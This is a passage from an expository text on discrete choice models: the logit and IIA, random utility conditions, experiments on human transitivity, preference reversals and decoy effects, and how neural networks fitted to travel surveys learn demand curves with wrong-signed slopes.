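That assumption implies that odds multiply, which one can check in the comparison data. If people prefer answer A to B by three to one, and B to C by two to one, they must prefer A to C by six to one, or 86 percent of the time. A reward model that scores each answer separately always follows this rule, even if the choices it learned from did not. Its scores cannot produce a cycle, so there is no point in checking them for one.

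### What the logit predicts when one attribute changes

In the commuter example, the car's probability changed at a rate of βP(1 − P) per dollar of driving cost. The same formula holds with more than two options. A change in an attribute of option i also shifts the probability of any other option j, at a rate of

−βPᵢPⱼ per unit,

where β is the attribute's coefficient. (TFResource omits the minus sign from one version of this formula, but the changes can't sum to zero without it.) With β = −0.3 and the shares above, another dollar of driving cost lowers the car's share at a rate of 7.5 points, of which the bus gains 4.5 and the train 3.

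Now suppose the city introduces a toll of $1.35. The full formula gives these shares:

| | Before the toll | After the toll | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.50 | 0.40 | −20% |
| Bus | 0.30 | 0.36 | +20% |
| Train | 0.20 | 0.24 | +20% |

The bus and train shares both grow by 20 percent because IIA keeps their odds at 3 to 2. If the tolled road runs beside the railway, one might instead expect eight of every ten displaced drivers to take the train, giving shares of 0.40 for the car, 0.32 for the bus and 0.28 for the train. No value of β can produce those shares. The prediction that 60 percent of displaced drivers will take the bus follows from the logit's assumptions and the original shares, and uses no evidence about where drivers go.

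### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard counterexample to IIA shows how wrong proportional switching can be. In TFResource's version, two-thirds of commuters drive and one-third take a blue bus. A competitor then starts running red buses on the same route and schedule. The sensible forecast is that two-thirds still drive and one-sixth ride each color of bus. The logit keeps the odds of car against blue bus at 2 to 1 and gives the red bus the same share as the blue one, so it predicts that only half of commuters drive. With ten colors of bus, it would predict that only one-sixth drive. According to the Nobel committee's paper, Gerard Debreu first raised this objection in 1960, against Luce's model.

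A price test can reveal the same fault. If the red bus becomes slightly cheaper, nearly all its new riders should come from the blue bus. In the logit, if cars start with a one-half share and each bus with one-quarter, two-thirds of the new riders come from cars.

Collecting more data doesn't fix the problem. In *A Neural Network Based Choice Model for Assortment Optimization*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) simulated shoppers of whom 60 percent buy product A and 40 percent buy nothing. When the shop adds a product identical to A, the true share buying nothing stays at 40 percent. A logit fitted to 8,000 simulated choices predicted 46 percent before the addition and 32 percent after it, a compromise that was wrong for both menus. A small neural network that took the whole menu into account predicted 42 percent each time.

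The logit fails here because it assumes that the noise is independent across options, but someone who dislikes waiting at bus stops will dislike red and blue buses alike. The nested logit allows related options to share some of their noise. The mixed logit averages the logit probabilities of different groups of people, and the average can violate IIA even when each group's choices satisfy it.

For example, suppose half of commuters live near the railway and have no bus, and 60 percent of them drive. The other half have a bus but no train, and 40 percent drive. The overall shares are again 0.5 car, 0.3 bus and 0.2 train. If both halves respond to the $1.35 toll according to the logit, the shares become 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The train's share grows by 25 percent and the bus's by only 15 percent, because more of the drivers live near the railway. McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that a mixed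 logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes.

A violation of IIA in a population is therefore not a sign of irrationality, but it can show that the plain logit is the wrong model. In 1984, Jerry Hausman and McFadden proposed a test that fits the logit once to the full menu and once to a subset of the options. If IIA holds, the two sets of coefficients should not differ systematically.

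A neural network with a softmax output obeys IIA if each option's score depends only on that option's own attributes. If the scores can also depend on other options' attributes, the softmax does not impose IIA, since any set of positive probabilities is the softmax of its own logarithms.

### What every random utility model requires

Even without the Gumbel assumption, random utility implies regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. This holds because, for any draw of the utilities, the best option on a menu is also the best on any subset of that menu that contains it.

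Regularity is all that random utility requires when there are three options, but four or more options bring further conditions. Suppose a shopper chooses tea A over tea B half the time. Adding tea C to the menu leaves A's probability at 0.5, and so does adding tea D instead. When C and D are both available, A's probability falls to 0.3. These probabilities satisfy regularity, but no random ranking can produce them. If A ranks above B but is not chosen from the full menu, C or D must rank above A, so adding that tea alone would also have lowered A's probability.

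Block and Marschak expressed such conditions in a single formula. For every option a and every menu A that contains it,

Σ (−1)^(number of options added to A) × P(a, B) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every menu B that contains all of A. Each sum is the probability that a ranks above everything else in A and below everything outside it, so it cannot be negative. For the menu of teas A and B, the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. Block and Marschak proved that random utility implies these inequalities, and *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) credits Jean-Claude Falmagne with the proof in 1978 that they are also sufficient. They play the role for probabilities that GARP plays for definite choices, but they need data from every menu. Ten options have 1,023 menus.

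McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that works with any collection of menus. It applies to lists of menus, which may include repeats, with one option or group of options marked on each. For each list, the probabilities of the marked choices must not add up to more than the largest number of marks that a single ranking's choices can match. If this holds for every possible list, some random utility model fits the data.

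*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2016) turned this axiom into a practical statistical test for household budgets. In the earlier example, buyers have a budget of 10 at prices (1, 2) and again at prices (2, 1). Part of each budget line lies inside the other budget, and a consistent buyer cannot choose from the inside part both times. If all buyers are consistent, the proportion who choose from the inside part the first time and the proportion who do the second time therefore add up to no more than 1. If 60 percent choose from it each time, the total is 1.2, and at least 20 percent of the buyers are inconsistent.

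This test is much weaker than checking each individual's choices. The random buyers in the previous section pass it comfortably as a population, with a total of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, even though one in nine of them violates GARP.

With more budgets, Kitamura and Stoye cut each one into pieces wherever it crosses another. All purchases from the same piece reveal the same preferences, so a computer can list every consistent pattern of choices. The test then asks whether some mixture of these patterns reproduces the observed proportions:

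π = Aν, with every entry of ν at least 0.

π contains the proportions, each column of A is one consistent pattern, and ν gives the patterns' weights. The test statistic measures how far π is from the nearest mixture Aν, and resampling the data shows how large that distance could be by chance alone.

Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to 26,341 observations from a British spending survey covering 1975 to 1999. The largest problem had 336,467 consistent patterns. The estimated proportions usually fell slightly outside the permitted set, but never significantly (the smallest p-value was 0.13). In one case, proportions that should total at most 1 added up to 1.006. Kitamura and Stoye explain that when two budgets are very similar, the true total can be just under 1, so sampling error often pushes the estimate above 1.

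The test could have failed to reject because it is weak, although in simulations it detected one inconsistent population 33 percent of the time with 100 buyers per budget and 98 percent with 1,000. The survey had between 715 and 1,509 observations a year. Sampling error is a smaller problem with a learned model whose probabilities the tester can read directly. For such a model, a total of 1.006 would be a real but tiny violation.

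### Why none of this makes demand fall with price

A model can satisfy all these axioms and still predict that people will buy more of something when its price rises. The rival model in the taxi example, with a coefficient of +0.20 per dollar, is a valid logit and obeys IIA, regularity and the Block–Marschak inequalities. TFResource advises modelers to reject any specification with a positive cost coefficient, which would be unnecessary if the logit ruled one out.

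The axioms treat a $6 car trip and an $8 car trip as two different options and don't require a ranking to put the cheaper one first. Random utility with additive noise does guarantee a law of demand for utility, but *Injectivity and the Law of Demand* (2019) points out that this law need not involve price.

The proof is the same as for quasilinear utility, except that the noise cancels rather than the value of the goods. Let V and V′ be the lists of systematic utilities before and after a change, and let d and d′ be the corresponding lists of choices, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. For any fixed draw of the noise, the earlier argument gives (V′ − V)·(d′ − d) ≥ 0. If the change does not alter the distribution of the noise, averaging over the noise replaces d and d′ with the choice probabilities P and P′, which gives (V′ − V)·(P′ − P) ≥ 0.

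If one option's systematic utility falls and the others stay the same, its probability can't rise. To conclude that demand falls with price, one must also assume that a higher price lowers that utility. In a plain logit, the sign of a single coefficient shows whether this holds. A mixed logit needs more care because the coefficient can vary across people. If its cost coefficient is normally distributed with mean −0.3 and standard deviation 0.2, the model implies that 6.7 percent of people prefer higher costs. A neural network may have no coefficient to inspect, so one has to test it by changing the price alone and seeing how the predicted probability responds.

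### Majority cycles and the triangle condition

Researchers often test pairwise choices for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if someone chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, they also choose a over c at least half the time. A model that chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with probability 0.6, fails this test because it chooses a over c with probability only 0.4.

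These probabilities are nevertheless consistent with random utility. Imagine five people with fixed rankings. Two rank the options a, b, c, and the other three rank them b, c, a; c, a, b; and c, b, a. Three of the five prefer a to b, three prefer b to c, and three prefer c to a, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person is consistent. A model that imitates one of these people at random would make each of these three choices with probability 0.6.

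Random utility requires the triangle condition instead:

P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2.

A ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences, so under any mixture of rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. This is the McFadden–Richter axiom applied to three pairs. The probabilities above add up to 1.8 and meet this condition, whereas three probabilities of 0.7 would add up to 2.1 and violate it.

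*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) also shows that a model can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle condition. Suppose a model always chooses a over b and b over c, but chooses a over c only half the time. It satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but its triangle sum is 2.5, above the limit of 2. No mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities, because every ranking that puts a above b and b above c must also put a above c. With up to five options, some mixture of rankings fits a full set of pairwise probabilities if all the triangle conditions hold. Six or more options require additional inequalities.

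The appropriate condition depends on whom the model represents. In a forecast for a whole city, a majority cycle may reflect differences in taste among commuters. That explanation doesn't apply to an agent acting for one person with settled preferences, so weak stochastic transitivity is the more relevant test for such an agent.

Whether choice probabilities count as consistent can depend on which condition is tested. Wasson and colleagues asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse and obtained 60 sets of probabilities, each covering every pair of seven moral principles. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 sets, but a mixture of rankings fitted only 13.

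Averaging such data can hide the failures. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) proves that averaging two sets of probabilities also averages their Block–Marschak sums. Sums of −0.1 under one prompt and +0.2 under another average to +0.05, so the violation disappears. The same can happen with pairwise choices. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the mixture test in all 12 of its sets but passed when Wasson and colleagues averaged them.

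## Which rationality assumptions hold for people

A model trained on human choices can copy people's inconsistencies along with their tastes, so a tester should know which consistency conditions people meet. How well people meet them varies a lot between conditions, and also depends on how the experimenter presents the options.

### Transitivity

By the late 1960s, several experiments had tested preferences for weak stochastic transitivity, and none had found a significant violation. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce one deliberately. He designed five gambles in which the chance of winning rises in small steps while the prize falls:

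| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning, which is hard to see, and choose the gamble with the larger prize. The difference between a and e is obvious, so he expected the same people to choose the gamble with the better odds. Someone who does this prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also prefers e to a.

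Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for this pattern and invited back the eight who showed it. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly according to his test. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose a over e only 15 percent of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain their preferences satisfied it.

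Tversky described a general class of rules that can behave this way. A person prefers x to y if

Σᵢ φᵢ(uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ)) > 0,

where uᵢ is the value of attribute i and φᵢ determines how much a given advantage on that attribute counts. If every φᵢ is a straight line, the rule amounts to adding up each option's utility separately, as in the commuter example, and cycles are impossible. If one φᵢ is flat near zero, small differences on that attribute count for nothing and cycles can occur. For such a person, the result of a one-attribute test depends on the size of the step. Raising the chance of winning from 7/24 to 8/24 might have no effect, although raising it to 11/24 has a large one.

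The cycles also depended on the exact gambles. In a follow-up with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute that the experiment found intransitive preferences. A person who switches among consistent rankings (the mixture model) can also produce a majority cycle, so they instead tested the triangle condition, under which the three choice proportions around a cycle can add up to at most 2. The student described above chose a over c 70 percent of the time, c over e 60 percent and e over a 85 percent, which adds up to 2.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily have produced violations of this size (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight students violated the mixture model significantly.

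Tversky's evidence is weaker than it first appeared, even on his own criterion, because his significance test used the wrong reference distribution. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne corrected the analysis in 1985 and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity, but most later papers that cited Tversky overlooked the correction.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two violated the mixture model significantly, and both came from the same student. A test at the 5 percent level could produce that many violations by chance.

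This doesn't rule out that a few people have intransitive preferences. In simulations, the test detected 76.6 percent of violations drawn at random, but it might detect a mild version of Tversky's threshold rule less often. One of Tversky's students described this rule in an interview, saying that he chose the higher payoff when the difference in odds was small and the higher probability when it was big. Anyone who actually follows that rule has intransitive preferences. Psychologists were still comparing explanations for such violations in 2024, when Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues published *Violations of transitive preference*. Still, cycles seem to be uncommon even among gambles designed to produce them, and Wasson and colleagues cite a later study that found transitivity in human moral judgments too. If a language model produces many cycles, they therefore can't be dismissed as typical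 human behavior.

### Agreement between choosing and pricing

Utility theory implies that someone who would rather play one bet than another should also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets such as the following:

- a safe bet with a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
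- a long shot with a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of them, 127 (73 percent) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 144 students never showed it. Carelessness would have produced both inconsistencies about equally often.

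The reversals make a person exploitable. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4 but would rather play the safe bet. A trader can sell them the long shot for $6, exchange it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4. The person then has neither bet and $2 less than they started with. In an experiment with real payoffs and careful instructions, 11 of 14 students reversed at least once. When the experimenter pointed out the inconsistency, six of the 11 soon changed some answers, three changed only after hearing how a trader could exploit them, and two refused to change anything.

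Experienced gamblers did no better. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) describes a game that Lichtenstein and Slovic ran in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people completed it with their own money. They published the study in a journal the following year. Players chose the safe bet in 229 of the pairs with favorable odds, and in 185 of these (81 percent) they put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 10 percent of the time. The stakes were modest, since most players valued their chips at five cents each.

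Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downward enough for the odds. Choosing between bets provides no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's, the more students offered a higher price for the long shot (a correlation of 0.55 across pairs). The same ratio had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). The researchers kept the average value of the two bets equal, so other features changed along with the prize and this was not a clean one-attribute test. But it suggests that an attribute can affect the prices people name while hardly affecting their choices.

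*The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) concludes that intransitivity can't adequately explain these reversals, even though the trader's exchanges go round in a circle. The main cause is that people's preferences depend on the method of asking, and in particular that they overprice long shots. A person's choices and prices could therefore each be transitive and still disagree. So a tester who wants to compare a model with people should ask both for the same kind of output. If the human data are choices and the model gives ratings or prices, the difference in method alone could cause a mismatch.

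### Adding an inferior option

People violate IIA in the way the red and blue bus example illustrated. Regularity is a much weaker requirement, and as late as 1977, Luce considered it the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, contradicted it by adding an option that hardly anyone wanted. They asked 153 students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, films for cameras, and television sets, each described by two attributes. The beers looked like this:

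| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target costs the same as the decoy and is better, so it dominates the decoy. The competitor doesn't, because it costs more. People who ignore the decoy should choose between the other two beers as before.

Instead, adding a decoy raised the target's share in 18 of 24 comparisons between groups of students, by an average of 9.2 percentage points over the six product classes. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 percent. No random utility model can produce such an increase, so this is a more serious problem for these models than the red bus. The effect was much smaller when Huber and colleagues gave 93 of the students the same choices again two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56 percent with the decoys and 53 percent without them,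 perhaps because many students repeated their earlier answers.

One possible explanation is that the decoy stretches the range of quality, which makes the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller. But a decoy with a quality of 30 worked no better than one with a quality of 40, so Huber and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. The decoy also gives people an easy comparison that favors the target.

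The effect, usually called the attraction effect, became one of the best-known findings in marketing. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that it depends on describing products with numbers. They presented the same options with one attribute shown as either a number or a picture. For gambles, the picture was a wheel with the chance of winning shaded, and for televisions, it was a photograph of the screen image.

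| Choice | Format | Target's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | Number | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Different gambles, 791 people | Number | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions, 240 people | Number | 33% | 57% |
| | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

The fall in the last row was not quite significant, and it did not recur when the researchers repeated the study with about 4,000 people online. Across their 38 studies, they found the attraction effect in four of the five cases that used only numbers, and in two of the five that added a picture or description to the numbers. They did not find it in any of the remaining 27, where people tasted drinks, saw photographs or otherwise judged at least one attribute without a number.

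Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce several well-known results. In one earlier study of 59 business students, the share choosing a combined print and web subscription rose from 43 to 72 percent when the menu also offered print alone at the same price. When Frederick and colleagues put the question to 2,003 people online, the share fell from 25 to 21 percent. Eighteen percent of those who saw the print-only subscription chose it, although the combined one included web access at no extra charge. Students in Huber and colleagues' experiment chose the dominated option only 2 percent of the time. The online respondents were probably reading less carefully, which is a reason not to treat every human answer in a data set as a preference.

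A decoy can also fail because people don't see that it is worse. Dominance is obvious between quality ratings of 50 and 40, but less so between two photographs. Huber and colleagues suspected that one type of decoy worked poorly because its inferiority was hard to notice. On this view, the bias exists but appears only when the options are easy to compare. Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization*, cite reports of context effects in field data, so the effect may not be limited to the laboratory.

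More recent evidence comes from machine learning. Jennifer Trueblood, Bill Holmes and William Hayes, whom MathPsych's *Information integration in decision making* lists as the presenters of the work, compared models that ignore the rest of the menu with models that take it into account. Schwartzstein (2025), in a *Discussion* of their paper at a Chicago workshop, writes the second kind as

U(x | S) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x, S) × uⱼ(x),

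where the weight wⱼ on each attribute can depend on the menu S. If the weights don't depend on S, the utility of x is the same on every menu. The two kinds of model predicted people's choices among realistic products equally well. The paper concludes that preferences in such choices are "largely insensitive to the context created by the choice set".

Schwartzstein finds the result intriguing but offers several interpretations. Artificial descriptions may create context effects in the laboratory, as Frederick and colleagues argue. Or the realistic menus may seldom have contained an option positioned to work as a decoy, so a model that allows for decoys would have had little chance to predict better, even if people were susceptible to them. He suggests using the new models to find menus that should produce the effect and then testing those.

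For anyone training or testing a model, the format of the options matters more than whether the attraction effect is "real". The effect is most reliable when options are presented as tables of numbers, as they often are in transport surveys and product comparisons. A model fitted to such data may give the target a higher utility than people would give it on another menu. De Peuter and colleagues mention context effects as a general obstacle to inferring utilities from choices. A tester can check for the effect by making a third option slightly worse on one attribute, so that the target dominates it, and seeing whether the odds between the other two options change.

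### Consistent spending

Most of the experiments above looked for particular mistakes, but budget experiments use GARP to test a person's choices as a whole. In 2007, Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv showed 93 students 50 budget lines each on a computer screen. Every point on a line divided money between two accounts, and the computer paid out only one of them, picked at random. The students' CCEI averaged about 0.95, far above the 0.60 that random choosers scored in the similar physician experiment mentioned earlier.

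In a study published in 2014, Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman gave 25 such budgets to 1,182 Dutch adults. The average score was lower, at about 0.88, and scores varied widely. People with more education or higher incomes scored higher on average, as did younger people and men. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes, education and family circumstances.

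That correlation doesn't establish that consistency makes people richer, since attentive people may be better at both the task and managing money. The low reliability of individual scores, described earlier, doesn't account for the correlation, because random error in a score usually weakens correlations.

People look less rational when the test is whether they satisfy GARP exactly. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analyze an experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2014) in which 154 people each chose from 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 people (13 percent) passed, although the average CCEI across all 154 was 0.870. These figures are compatible because a single slip in 50 choices can be enough to fail. Most people come fairly close to maximizing some utility function but few do it perfectly, so it would be unreasonable to demand a perfect GARP score from a model meant to imitate people.

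Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee sensible choices in these experiments. Suppose the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, and a dollar in account A costs $2 while a dollar in account B costs $1. Putting $40 in A and $10 in B costs $90. Putting $10 in A and $40 in B gives the same chances of the same payments and costs only $60. Nobody who likes money should choose the first division, but a person who always puts everything in account A, even when A is more expensive, satisfies GARP. Detecting violations of this type of dominance would require a separate test.

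### Why demand can slope down without rationality

When the price of something rises, people on average buy less of it, but this doesn't by itself show that they are choosing sensibly. Becker showed in 1962 that the budget alone can produce the same pattern, using the random consumers that appeared earlier as a benchmark for GARP tests.

Suppose three shoppers have $12 each to spend on apples and pears, and decide at random how much to spend on apples. The price of apples then rises from $1 to $2, and they decide at random again:

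| Shopper | Spends on apples at $1 | Apples bought | Spends on apples at $2 | Apples bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $2 | 2 | $10 | 5 |
| Ben | $6 | 6 | $2 | 1 |
| Cal | $10 | 10 | $6 | 3 |
| Average | $6 | 6 | $6 | 3 |

When the price of apples rises, Ann buys more of them, but average demand halves. All the shoppers ignore the price, and average demand falls only because the same money buys fewer apples.

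Suppose there are many shoppers, and each is equally likely to spend any amount from $0 to $12 on apples, whatever the price. Average spending is always $6, so average demand is 6 divided by the price, which is a smooth curve with an elasticity of −1. But when the price doubles, one shopper in four still buys more apples than before.

Compensating the shoppers for the price rise doesn't change the conclusion. If pears cost $1, each shopper needs another $6 to afford the old average basket of six apples and six pears. With $18 each, they spend an average of $9 on apples and buy 4.5, still fewer than six. Average demand therefore obeys even the income-compensated law of demand, which was derived earlier from GARP. Yet many of these shoppers would violate GARP if they faced enough budgets that cross.

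A downward-sloping demand curve is weak evidence of rationality when the chooser has to spend a fixed budget, because random choices would also produce one on average. This includes a language model that divides a shopping budget between goods.

Becker's argument doesn't carry over to a choice of one item from a menu. A commuter who tosses a coin to choose between the car and the train drives half the time, whether driving costs $6 or $8. If a commuter becomes less likely to drive when the price rises, they must be responding to the price, unless they can no longer afford the car. But this response alone doesn't show that their preferences are consistent, since someone with Tversky's cycles can also respond to price in the right direction.

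### How well people meet each assumption

| Assumption | What it requires | How well people satisfy it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Preferring a to b and b to c means preferring a to c | Well, if preferences can vary from moment to moment | Occasionally, when small differences on one attribute are easy to ignore |
| Agreement between choosing and pricing | The option a person would choose also gets the higher price | Poorly for some bets, with 81% reversals after choosing the safe bet in Las Vegas | When a safe bet competes with a long shot that has a large prize |
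| Dominance | Nobody picks an option that another one beats | Well when it is obvious, with 2% violations among students | When people are inattentive or the comparison is hard |
| IIA | Other options don't affect the odds between two options | Poorly | When a new option resembles one of the two |
| Regularity | Adding an option never raises another's share | Well in most realistic choices tested | When numbers make it obvious that one option dominates the new one |
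| GARP | One utility function explains all the purchases | Approximately, with average CCEIs of 0.87 to 0.95, but only 13% passed exactly with 50 three-good budgets | When there are many budgets, so that one slip is enough |
| Law of demand | People buy less when the price rises | Well on average, but random shoppers on a budget would too | For individuals who choose erratically, and when buyers treat the price as a signal |

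## Neural networks that predict human choices, and the demand curves they learn

Neural networks trained on people's choices often have the same fault as the Chicago network in the first section. That network forecast better than a logit, but it sometimes predicted more demand at a higher cost.

### From written utilities to learned ones

An analyst fitting a logit has to write the utility function by hand, and usually tries several versions before the fit and the coefficient signs look acceptable. In the late 2010s, travel researchers began using neural networks to learn the function instead. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis: Extracting Complete Economic Information for Interpretation*, fitted such networks to a Singapore travel survey. The last step of the network is a softmax, so the numbers entering it can be read as utilities. A logit is the special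 case with no hidden layers. Researchers can calculate elasticities and values of time by measuring how the predicted choice probabilities move when an input changes.

These quantities were often unreliable. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can forecast equally well but give different values for them, and some of the curves were not monotonic. Averages over many training runs or many travelers were more reliable than any single result, but Feng and colleagues report that several studies found irregular curves even after averaging. Retail researchers adopted similar methods. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2022 network by Gabel and Timoshenko that predicts purchases from large product ranges.

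### How a demand curve comes to slope upward

A network's demand curve comes from repeating the one-attribute test for a single traveler at a series of driving costs and plotting the probability of driving. Feng and colleagues did this for an average Chicago traveler, and none of the separately trained networks produced a curve that fell steadily.

Most of these networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z). A ReLU gives zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line, so each unit can put a bend in the curve. Take the commuter from the first section, whose train trip has a utility of −2.9, and suppose a network has added two bends to the utility of driving at cost c:

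V_car = −1.0 − 0.3c + 0.5 × max(0, c − 7) − 0.5 × max(0, c − 9).

| Driving cost | $6 | $7 | $9 | $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(car) | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.332 |

The probability rises by ten points between $7 and $9, although it is much lower at $12 than at $6.

Training can produce such bends because it rewards any pattern that improves the fit. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, suggest that if wealthier travelers make the more expensive trips and also strongly prefer to drive, a model can learn that higher costs go with more driving. Chance can also bend the curve, especially in small samples. If the data include only a few trips near $8, a handful of unusual choices are enough to bend it there.

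Predictions are even worse at prices outside the range of the data, because a ReLU curve continues in a straight line beyond its last bend. If the commuter data stopped at $8, nothing in them would produce the second bend, so the curve would keep rising and P(car) would reach 0.80 at $15.

### A metric for wrong-signed responses

Until 2024, the field had no agreed way to say how bad a network's curves were. Feng and colleagues proposed behavioral regularity, which applies a one-attribute test to every trip in the data:

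B = (1/N) × Σₙ 1{ΔPₙ/Δcₙ < ε}.

For each trip n, the tester slightly raises the cost cₙ of one option and measures the change in that option's probability Pₙ. The indicator 1{…} counts the trip if the slope is below a threshold ε. *Strong* regularity, the version in the first section, sets ε just below zero, while *weak* regularity sets it just above zero, so a flat response also counts.

Weak regularity minus strong regularity gives the share of trips where predicted demand is flat, and the share where it rises with cost is one minus weak regularity. The plain Chicago network scored 0.888 on strong regularity and 0.922 on weak regularity, so its predicted demand was flat in 3.4 percent of trips and rose with cost in 7.8 percent. Both scores use the slope only at each trip's own cost, so they can miss an irregularity elsewhere on that traveler's demand curve. They also don't reflect the size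 of a correctly signed response.

### Penalizing slopes with the wrong sign

Feng and colleagues then used the slopes in training. Ordinary training minimizes a prediction error, and they added a penalty for every slope with the wrong sign:

prediction error + λ × Σₙ max(0, ∂Pₙ/∂cₙ).

At a cost of $8, the commuter in the example above has P(car) = 0.5 and a slope of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 per dollar, which adds 0.05λ to the total. At $6 the slope is about −0.075, which adds nothing because it is negative. The weight λ determines how much worse the fit can get in exchange for removing a wrong sign. Haj-Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models*, had already built such expectations into training, and *DIM* (2025) has since proposed a penalty that measures violations against a straight-line baseline.

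The experiments used trips from a 2018–2019 Chicago survey and a London survey. In each city, one test used 10,000 trips and another used 1,000, both split at random between training and evaluation. A third test trained the models on cheaper trips and evaluated them on the most expensive fifth. The cutoff was a driving cost of $11.41 in Chicago and a public transit fare of £2.90 in London. The networks had four hidden layers of 100 units, and each score is the average of ten training runs.

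The table reports fit as log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigned to people's actual choices. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit, but only values in the same row are comparable.

| | Fit: logit | Fit: plain network | Fit: with penalty | Strong regularity: logit | Plain network | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 10,000 trips | −1426.3 | −1351.9 | −1344.3 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.990 |
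| London, 10,000 trips | −1366.9 | −1292.0 | −1288.6 | 0.993 | 0.950 | 0.994 |
| Chicago, 1,000 trips | −380.2 | −375.1 | −367.9 | 0.996 | 0.664 | 0.985 |
| London, 1,000 trips | −331.2 | −322.6 | −328.8 | 0.998 | 0.904 | 0.999 |
| Chicago, unfamiliar costs | −2025.7 | −1356.1 | −1243.5 | 0.984 | 0.317 | 0.857 |
| London, unfamiliar fares | −1301.6 | −1137.9 | −1110.4 | 0.980 | 0.185 | 0.968 |

In the first row, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the choice a traveler actually made was 0.490 for the logit, 0.509 for the plain network and 0.511 for the network with the penalty. The penalty thus removed nearly all the wrong signs while improving the fit very slightly. The fit got worse only in the London test with 1,000 trips, and even there a version of the penalty that acts on utilities instead of probabilities improved it, to −317.8.

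The plain network's most worrying result came on unfamiliar London fares. For about 79 percent of trips, it predicted that a higher fare would attract passengers (its weak regularity was 0.207). Yet it fitted the travelers' choices much better than the logit did. The expensive trips were also much longer than the others, so the fares weren't the only unfamiliar input.

Feng and colleagues expect irregular curves to be more common in deeper networks, since extra layers allow more complicated shapes. Their results give this mixed support. TasteNet, a simpler model with one hidden layer, scored 0.998 on strong regularity with 10,000 Chicago trips, well above the deep network's 0.888. With 1,000 trips, TasteNet scored 0.659 and the deep network 0.664. TasteNet also restricts utility to be linear in cost, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

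A more familiar type of penalty, which discourages steep slopes in either direction, did not help. In the large Chicago sample, it lowered the network's strong regularity to between 0.706 and 0.857, depending on the version. When the penalty was very strong, weak regularity approached 1 and strong regularity approached 0 because the curves became flat.

### Satisfying a constraint by not responding

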